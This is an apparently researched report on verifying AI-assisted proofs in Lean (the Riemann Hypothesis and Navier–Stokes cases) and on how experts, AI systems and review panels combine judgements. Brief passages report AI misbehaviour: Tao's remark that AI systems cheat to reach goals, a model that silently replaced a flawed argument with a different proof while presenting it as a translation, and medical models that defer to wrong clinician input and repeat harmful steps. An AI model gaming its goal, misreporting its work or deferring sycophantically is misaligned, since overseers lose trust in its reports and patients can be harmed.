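A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Buzzard had happened to publish a guide to such checks on 12 November. Torres (2026) lists the guide's four questions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

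| Buzzard's question | Who or what can answer it | Answer in the Riemann case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? | People who know the subject | Yes; the proof used a statement already in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with enough computing power | Yes; dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | A comparison program | Yes, according to two such programs |
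| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Independently written checkers | No sign of it; several accepted the proof |

Only the first question needs an expert in number theory. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* a year before the proof appeared. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. This is why the statement excludes 1, which might otherwise look suspicious.

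A specialist has to look for details like this because formal language can differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so it is a theorem that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 17, because there are no such primes.

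Alpöge made such mistakes less likely by using Mathlib's statement, which was written by other people with no stake in his proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested the statement indirectly, by checking whether the new proof led to other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. A wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have shown up in that check.

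The second question is easy to answer, because the people who compiled the code got the same proof file, and Sutherland's isolated rebuild matched it byte for byte.

The third question is separate because a file can compile and still prove the wrong thing. A theorem labelled "Riemann Hypothesis" might use a definition of the zeta function that was altered elsewhere in the same file. A comparison program takes a trusted statement of the theorem from outside the file and checks that the submitted code proves it using only permitted axioms. Lean's developers launched one, Comparator, in June 2026. AI systems are a particular reason to run this check. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao says that if AI systems get a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

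As for the fourth question, Lean's kernel has had bugs, and a proof found by a powerful search might depend on one. Programmers have therefore written other kernels in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that these kernels are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, nanoda, checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers ran on an export, a plain record of the proof's steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

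Together, these checks leave very little doubt about the steps. Sutherland put the chance of something odd at "approximately zero". But the independent kernels would all check the same statement, so they do not protect against a wrong one. It therefore matters a lot that people had read Mathlib's version before anybody needed it.

The announcement's wording also needed care, because Alpöge claimed the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis too, and mathematicians use that name for claims of different breadth. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) specifies that his proof covers a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and that the joint certificate was for the original Riemann Hypothesis.

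### Making the proof readable

Many news reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologised. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The joke did not affect the checks, which had used only the code.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that both establish the same five main results and passed independent checks. With a proof assistant, people can cut a proof this heavily without much risk, because the kernel will reject the shortened proof if they remove a necessary step.

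Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps. His longer account had reached 265 pages by 22 November but was still incomplete, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two other projects published accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had reviewed either account in full when Root.cz described them on 1 December. A fluent explanation of a correct proof may be wrong, and the kernel can't check the explanation.

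A more modest explanation may be more useful to a reader. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December. Holtz proves that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if a certain weighted sum over prime numbers never grows faster than a stated limit, because a zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing above that limit. She relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the sum stays within the limit. A number theorist can read her half of the argument in an afternoon and know exactly which claim they are trusting the software to prove.

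The same caution applies to results that other people build on the proof. Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math, an AI organisation, announced an extension to further zeta functions. The code compiled, but it used three extra axioms, each meant to express a published theorem. The kernel can confirm that the extension follows from these axioms, but someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than its theorem, the whole extension could be wrong.

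### When the code and the paper contain different proofs

The Riemann proof had no written version that could differ from its code. In September, OpenAI claimed to have proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and it published both a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that the code had passed tests with checkers that members of the Lean community built themselves (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*). Mathematicians were still arguing over whether the theorem answers the original prize question.

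As mentioned earlier, Anders Hansen's team found that the code and the paper do not correspond. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain how this can happen, starting with a simple case. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof based on two false claims, that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean.

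The chatbot returned a correct proof, which uses the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and *x* + 1 is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1. Lean accepted this proof. But someone who saw only the wrong proof and was told that its "translation" had compiled would conclude that the wrong proof was right.

This happens because the AI drafts code, tries to compile it, and revises it until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in that process rewards keeping to the original argument. If the original has a flaw, the AI can only succeed by departing from it.

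Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's code. One concerns a lemma that takes a function, undoes a certain kind of differentiation, and limits how sharply the result can vary. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest theorem in the code uses *m* + 5.

Both proofs break the function into waves of different frequencies, and the extra derivative comes from how each proof adds them up. For a wave of frequency *k*, taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies its size by up to about *k*ᵐ, and undoing the differentiation can multiply it by *k* again. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*ᵐ⁺⁴, so each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*³. The problem is two-dimensional, so the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows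 in proportion to *k*, and the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses *m* + 5 derivatives, which reduces each contribution to about 1/*k*⁴. This makes the sum easier to bound but the theorem weaker, because it assumes more about the function.

In their other example, about the pressure in the fluid, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. The written proof cites a published theorem that the Lean proof avoids.

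Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the code establishes the theorem. The paper's count of four derivatives seems to work within its own argument. They object that Lean has not checked it, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. This matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because they may need the four-derivative version, which nobody has formalised.

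They also prove that faithful translation is extremely hard in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. That result covers every possible text, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did so with help from the same AI model. The model took just over three minutes to point out each mismatch, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. This fits Leike's view that people can judge a reported bug more easily than find one.

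Authors can do some of this work for their readers. *The exponent $3/4$ for the exceptional sets of the equations $K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z$* (2026), a paper about writing fractions as sums of simpler ones, comes with some 25,000 lines of Lean and a list of places where the formal statements differ from the text. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) lists what its code leaves out. For some of the paper's results, the code assumes three facts, partly because they depend on the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis.

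The second paper also shows a limit of automatic checks. Its 110 formal theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so a report on the axioms shows nothing unusual. The report doesn't list the paper's three assumptions because they are written into the theorems as conditions ("if these facts hold, then..."). A reviewer has to read the theorem statements to find them.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

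OpenAI's release in October 2026 was a much larger test. It contained 722 manuscripts, and Torres puts the number of results at 377. Only 127 solutions came with machine-checkable code. To check the rest, about two-thirds of the results, somebody had to read the argument or formalise it themselves.

Even the 127 needed checks beyond compilation. According to Torres, Buzzard noted when he published his four questions that many of OpenAI's October results had not yet been tested on the last two. OpenAI had compiled the code, but outsiders could not assume that it proved the stated theorems and did not exploit a bug.

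Other researchers have since done parts of this work. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several projects. One ran the comparison program and recorded revisions, and another, MathVet, checked whether the formal statements matched the manuscripts. Alex Kontorovich wrote his own Lean proof of a result about where the zeta function has no zeros. Joris Roos formalised an estimate from a manuscript, using a plan based on OpenAI's argument.

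The same paper shows how a reader could mistake what the code covers. The Calderón problem is to determine whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object reveal how well each part of its interior conducts. OpenAI's published Lean proof on this subject shows that, for very irregular materials, different interiors can produce the same measurements. It doesn't cover the theorem in the paper's title, which is that for smoothly varying materials the measurements do determine the interior (in a suitable sense), even if the material conducts better in some directions than in others. Someone who read only that OpenAI had "formalised its Calderón result" could easily think the title theorem had been machine-checked.

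These projects are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 722 manuscripts are wrong. To do that, somebody would have to count the manuscripts OpenAI has corrected or withdrawn, separating those that came with code from those that didn't. Even then, the count would be too low if people had read only the most interesting papers closely.

### Is a proof still a proof if nobody has read it?

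Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to machine-checked proofs that computer programs are correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process, in which colleagues read it, explain it to students, simplify it, use the theorem in their own work, and find errors along the way. Formal proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would do this with them. DeMillo and colleagues concluded that people would not trust such proofs in the same way.

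Supporters of formal methods reacted angrily, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A better reply is that the social process misses errors. The error in Kempe's proof, for example, went unnoticed for 11 years. A kernel, by contrast, checks the ten-millionth step as strictly as the first. Human proofs also depend on trust, and the mathematician Andrew Granville told Live Science that he suspects problems in some well-known ones.

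The Riemann case suggests another reply, that people can direct the social process at the parts that need it. Mathematicians use and discuss Mathlib's definitions constantly, several groups have written their own checkers, and dozens of volunteers rebuilt the proof. These people could find a false definition or a faulty kernel without anyone reading 17 million lines. Others then began to simplify and explain the argument, much as DeMillo and colleagues said mathematicians do.

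Part of their objection still stands. They pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no formal method can check the step from that idea to a formal specification. The same step caused the trouble in the Yang–Mills case, where the first formal theorem was too weak to support OpenAI's announcement.

Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere and to understand why a result holds, as well as to confirm that it is true. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters that the Riemann proof was "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a Millennium prize. Its president has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided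 whether to award the prize for this proof.

Tao describes the difference as how far people have "digested" a proof. According to Torres, Tao compared three AI-assisted results from 20 November. A claimed proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. A new one about Navier–Stokes was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it existed only in Lean, but on that day it was the one mathematicians had most reason to believe. A digested proof can be wrong, as Kempe's was, so it helps to ask separately whether people understand an argument and whether anything has checked it.

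### What is left for the expert, and why other fields lack a checker

An expert reviewing a formalised proof no longer has to look for invalid steps, but still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the announced result, whether the code assumes anything extra, and whether the statement covers the result they want to use. This takes far less reading, but it still takes expertise. A newcomer to number theory would not know whether the exclusion of 1 in Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was harmless. The expertise margin matters less, though, because a reviewer who could never have found a proof of the hypothesis can still understand its one-line statement.

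Most other arguments can't go through the same process. In pure mathematics, everybody accepts the same few axioms, and a valid proof from them is conclusive. In a medical argument, the premises are claims about the world, such as that a trial measured blood pressure correctly or that patients in one country will respond like those in another. A kernel can't check such claims. The conclusion is also usually probable rather than certain, so a new trial can overturn it even if nobody made a logical mistake.

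Suppose a hospital receives 100 flawed arguments for new treatments, of which 80 have a false premise and 20 have an invalid step. A perfect proof assistant would reject the 20 and pass the 80. A reviewer who heard that software had verified an argument might even check its premises less carefully.

Outside mathematics, people may also disagree about how to define the terms. Mathlib's contributors could agree on a definition of the zeta function because mathematicians already had one. Doctors may disagree about when a patient has recovered, and politicians about whether a housing policy is fair. Somebody could formally define "recovered" or "fair", but people who reject the definition would have no reason to accept a conclusion that depends on it.

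Proof assistants can help with the mathematical parts of these arguments. Lean's developers list a library for mathematical statistics and another, EconLib, for economic theory. With such a library, an economist could prove that a minimum wage raises employment in a model where one firm dominates the local job market. To apply the result to an actual town, the economist would have to find out how many employers compete for its workers.

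## When an expert's override makes the result worse

Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof checker to settle a disagreement between an expert and an AI system, so somebody has to decide whose answer stands. Hospitals and courts mostly leave this to the expert, who can override the system by replacing its answer with their own. This lets the expert correct the system's mistakes, but the expert may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

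### Counting both kinds of override

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the system is right. When it is wrong, the expert overrides it with probability *c*, and the replacement is right with probability *r*. When it is right, the expert overrides it with probability *o*, which makes the result wrong. The veto then changes accuracy by

(1 − q)·c·r − q·o.

The first term counts the errors the expert fixes, and the second counts the right answers the expert replaces with wrong ones. In this invented example, the expert overrides half of the system's wrong answers (*c* = 0.5), gives the correct answer in 80% of those cases (*r* = 0.8), and overrides 10% of the system's right answers (*o* = 0.1).

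| System's accuracy | Errors fixed per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy | Break-even *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | +5 points | 17.1% |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | −5 points | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.9 | −9.5 points | 0.4% |

Overrides break even when the two terms are equal, which happens at *o* = (1 − q)·c·r / q. If the system is right 90% of the time and the expert fixes 40% of its errors, this rate is 0.04/0.9, or about 4.4%. The expert therefore lowers accuracy by overriding more than about one in 23 of the system's right answers.

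The expert behaves the same way in every row, so a veto that was useful with an old system can become harmful with a better one. The table may even overstate how well the expert does with strong systems, because *c* and *r* will fall as *q* rises if the remaining errors are the difficult ones.

### Experts, AI and both together

The formula predicts that a person with the final say will often do worse than a strong system working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better.

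In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

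Giving an expert a good AI system usually helps, but using the system alone may still be better. A study that only compares experts with AI to experts without it can't show whether the system would do better alone.

The averages cover very different tasks, from diagnosis to creative writing, and results varied widely between experiments. The combinations also included many arrangements besides a veto. Combinations where people and AI handled different parts of a task tended to do better, though the team warns that other features of the experiments may explain this. AI agents searched for and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

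In a 2024 medical trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to an ordinary language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same cases to test whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticised both. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others made their own diagnosis first.

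| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians clearly benefited from using the AI, but there is no sign that they improved on it. The small gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, especially since the AI-alone score is based on 30 answers. Among physicians who diagnosed first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

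The gap can be much larger. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians were right far less often than the AI that advised them.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better system

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what goes wrong when experts combine an AI's judgement with their own. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist worked in four setups, with or without the AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

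The AI, an academic system that read only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own assessments about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, but only by about 4%.

The gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's estimates helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

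Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both assessments came from the same image. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows fluid in the lungs. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of fluid, and the AI also estimates 30% because of the same shadow. The radiologist's estimate should stay near 30%. A radiologist who counted the AI's estimate as independent evidence, at full weight, would raise the chance to about 62%.

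In theory, underweighting the AI only loses some of its benefit, while double counting can make a radiologist perform worse than without it. Double counting therefore explains why uncertain estimates did harm. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found both mistakes among 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians revised their beliefs 41% less for an AI prediction than for an equally accurate dipstick test, which suggests that some distrusted the AI because it was an AI.

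If the radiologists had combined their own judgement with the AI's well, the result would have been more accurate than either alone. Because they did not, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best given either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

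A judge who releases more defendants will see more of them reoffend, even if the judge assesses risk perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those people had been in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score. The researchers used the behaviour of the people those judges released to estimate how the whole group would behave, extrapolating to a release rate of 100%.

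The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the less successful ones, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest had almost no bearing on the person in front of them.

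A court therefore can't identify good reviewers by counting their overrides. It would also struggle to identify them by their results, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to be reliable, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge.

The algorithm was a points system, far simpler than current AI, and the law gave judges a single, measurable aim. In many policy decisions, people disagree about the aim itself. An expert who overrides a system because they value something else has not necessarily made an error, and the system's output can't show who is right.

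### Changing the system's answer by disagreeing with it

An expert can also override a language model without meaning to. If a doctor mentions their own diagnosis, the model may move towards it and present the result as its own analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently. Yet in a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first.

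*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) measured this effect in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses, first on its own and then after seeing a clinician's reasoning. The model's list included the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often than before when the clinician's reasoning included it, and 5.4 points less often when the reasoning left it out. The gain partly reflects copying, since the clinician had supplied the answer.

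The misleading reasoning also included recommendations for harmful next steps. In 20 attempts at each case, the average model repeated, at least once, 41% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially causing severe harm and 32% of those they thought could kill the patient.

In another test, the clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. Ideally, a model would change its diagnosis whenever the clinician was right and keep it whenever the clinician was wrong. None of the models came close to this. GPT-4o gave up nearly every answer, right or wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning kept most of its right answers but also most of its wrong ones.

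How useful either pattern is depends on how often the clinician is right. The table applies the measured rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements in which exactly one side is right and the clinician always argues. It shows how many correct answers the model gains or loses overall.

| Model | Switches when clinician is right | Switches when clinician is wrong | Net change if clinician is right in 50 | Net change if clinician is right in 20 |
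|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | +2 | −58 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | +20 | −19 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | +10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% | +3 | −3 |

A model that defers easily works well with an expert who is often right, but when the expert is weaker than the model, deferring loses the model's advantage. The clinicians in this test argued for plausible but wrong diagnoses, and most models deferred less when the wrong diagnosis was implausible.

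Lopez and colleagues found that when clinicians began their message by saying they were not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and still benefited from good input. The researchers also recommend getting the model's answer before telling it the clinician's view, at least for models that are easily swayed.

Newer models still sometimes accept a user's mistake. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the two most resistant models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a patient's wrong belief in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations when the belief resembled the correct diagnosis. A clinician might have more influence than a patient. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of Qwen 3 became much less accurate when a wrong suggestion came from a supposed expert. The models used their reasoning to justify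 the suggestion, so longer reasoning is not a dependable defence.

### The case for keeping the veto

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors are far worse than others. In the example where the system is right 90% of the time, the expert fixes four of its ten errors per 100 cases and changes nine right answers to wrong ones. Suppose one of the ten errors is catastrophic, the expert is as likely to fix it as any other, and the expert's own mistakes are all ordinary. The veto then prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if the catastrophic error is more than 13.5 times as bad as an ordinary one, which it easily could be in medicine.

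Most trials are too small to test this argument. If a system makes a catastrophic error in one case in 1,000, a trial with 250 different cases has about a 78% chance of including none. The argument also depends on experts catching such errors without introducing their own, such as changing a correct diagnosis of a heart attack to indigestion.

Experts may also know things that the system doesn't. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, and the best judges apparently found useful information outside the risk score. This advantage will shrink where systems gain access to the same records, but it will last longer when the information isn't written down, such as a patient's remark that they have stopped taking their tablets.

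Finally, someone must answer for the decision. A patient who suffers harm can ask a doctor to explain and can take a complaint to a regulator or court. But accountability does not guarantee better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants barely changed.

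A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows the algorithm can point to it if the defendant reoffends. Overriding it removes that defense, so a formal right to override may be weaker in practice than it looks.

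Experts can be accountable without being free to override the system whenever they choose. A hospital could make a senior doctor answerable for choosing the system, monitoring its results and deciding which cases it handles alone. Patients and courts might not accept this arrangement, even if it led to fewer errors.

### When a limited veto does better

Many of these arguments support a veto in some cases and not in others. A limited veto lets the expert override the system only in cases defined in advance. It is better than no veto if overrides in those cases fix more errors than they cause, and better than an unrestricted veto if overrides in all other cases cause more errors than they fix. Both conditions must hold for the limited veto to be the best of the three options.

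The earlier formula shows where to draw the line. Overrides raise accuracy when

q < c·r / (c·r + o).

With *c* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *o* = 0.1, this means cases where the system is right less than 80% of the time. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases. The system is right in 95% of the 800 routine cases and in 70% of the other 200, where it lacks part of the patient's history. Overall it is right in 90% of cases, as before.

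| | Routine cases (800) | Incomplete history (200) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone: right answers | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Errors the expert fixes | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Right answers the expert spoils | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Free veto: right answers | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Limited veto: right answers | 760 | 150 | 910 |

The limited veto gives 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for no veto and 85% for a free one. All of its advantage over the free veto comes from preventing overrides in routine cases. Accuracy would rise further if the experts did better in the cases they can still override, as they might if they had the missing history. If they corrected 60% of the errors in those cases and overturned only 5% of the right answers, accuracy would reach 92.9%.

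The definition has to be something that people can check without deciding who is right. "The system did not have the patient's allergy record" meets that test, but "the system's answer seems wrong" would let experts override the system whenever they disagreed with it. The hospital could also use the system's stated confidence, provided it had tested whether low confidence predicts errors.

In the radiology experiment, seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists worse on uncertain cases, which are natural ones to refer to an expert. The expert may therefore do better to decide these cases without seeing the estimate. When the problem is a missing fact, the expert could instead give the system that fact and ask for a new answer, withholding their own diagnosis to avoid steering it.

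To decide well when experts may override a system, an organisation has to know how often they override correct answers, and its ordinary records may not show this. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended. Where delay does little harm, the organisation could ask experts to record the overrides they would have made, let the system's answers stand, and count how often the experts and the system each turned out to be right. Catastrophic errors would need a separate rule. A hospital might still let any doctor immediately stop a treatment that seems dangerous, even if many of the stops proved unnecessary, because a short delay usually does much less harm than a death.

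## Panels, red teams and adversarial review

When one expert's judgement isn't reliable enough, asking several works well if they miss different flaws. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding the flaw in an argument, and the panel rejects the argument if any of them finds it. If their chances are independent, all five miss the flaw with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the panel catches about 83% of flaws.

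Now suppose that half the flaws are invisible to all five, perhaps because they trained in the same field, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But the panel catches only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.49,

or about half of all flaws. These reviewers have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and hiring more people like them barely helps.

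| Reviewers | Detection rate, independent errors | Detection rate, half the flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

The result also depends on how the panel combines its members' opinions. If errors are independent, a majority vote of five reviewers would catch only about 16% of flaws, fewer than a single reviewer, because at least three people would have to find the same one. If half the flaws are invisible to all five, it would catch about 34%, slightly more than one reviewer. But if one objection is enough to reject an argument, five reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of sound arguments would together reject about 41% of them.

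A better rule is that any reviewer can stop an argument but must say exactly where the flaw is, and someone else then checks the objection. Judging a reported flaw is much easier than finding one, as Leike said of bugs in code. If the check rules out nine in ten mistaken objections, the panel rejects only about 5% of sound arguments.

### Getting reviewers to miss different flaws

Choosing people with different training helps most. Suppose an outsider replaces one of the five reviewers and catches 60% of the flaws that the others can't see, but none of the rest. The outsider catches 30% of all flaws, like each of the others, but the panel now catches about 79% instead of 49%.

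Reviewers also need separate tools. If all five ask the same chatbot to summarise a long argument, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, much as OPERA's second run repeated the first run's mistake because it used the same timing system.

Finally, reviewers should write down their judgements before they talk to one another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested how discussion affects panels of language models. They gave some members a correct general belief about a topic and others a false one. Each member read arguments for and against a specific claim, gave an answer, discussed it with the others, and answered again.

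| Seven-member panels | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority members who gave up a right answer | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Minority members who gave up a wrong answer | 8.6% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy before discussion | 50.9% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy after discussion | 48.1% | 64.3% |

Discussion helped the mixed panels. Panels of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, but this could be chance. The members of mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone. In three-member panels of identical models, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Minority members changed their answers 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% when it did not.

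Discussion did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four were right 63.0% of the time before a short discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Combining their separate answers in a vote that gave confident people more weight produced the right answer 65.3% of the time, only slightly better than about 61% for individuals.

### Delphi panels

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep senior or talkative experts from dominating a group. A facilitator sends the experts the same questions, and they answer anonymously, with reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the final answers, including any disagreement.

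In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. In most of these studies, people made estimates or forecasts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well Delphi groups find flaws.

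The majority can still sway anonymous panelists, because they see a summary of the group's answers. In a 1971 study of educational goals in Virginia, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that the group had rated an unpopular goal highly, and the participants then rated it higher than before.

A summary of opinions can also hide the most useful finding. If one of five reviewers finds a real flaw, the typical opinion is still that the argument is sound. A facilitator reviewing an AI argument should therefore circulate the objections and the reasons for them, but not the number of reviewers who approved.

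### Red teams

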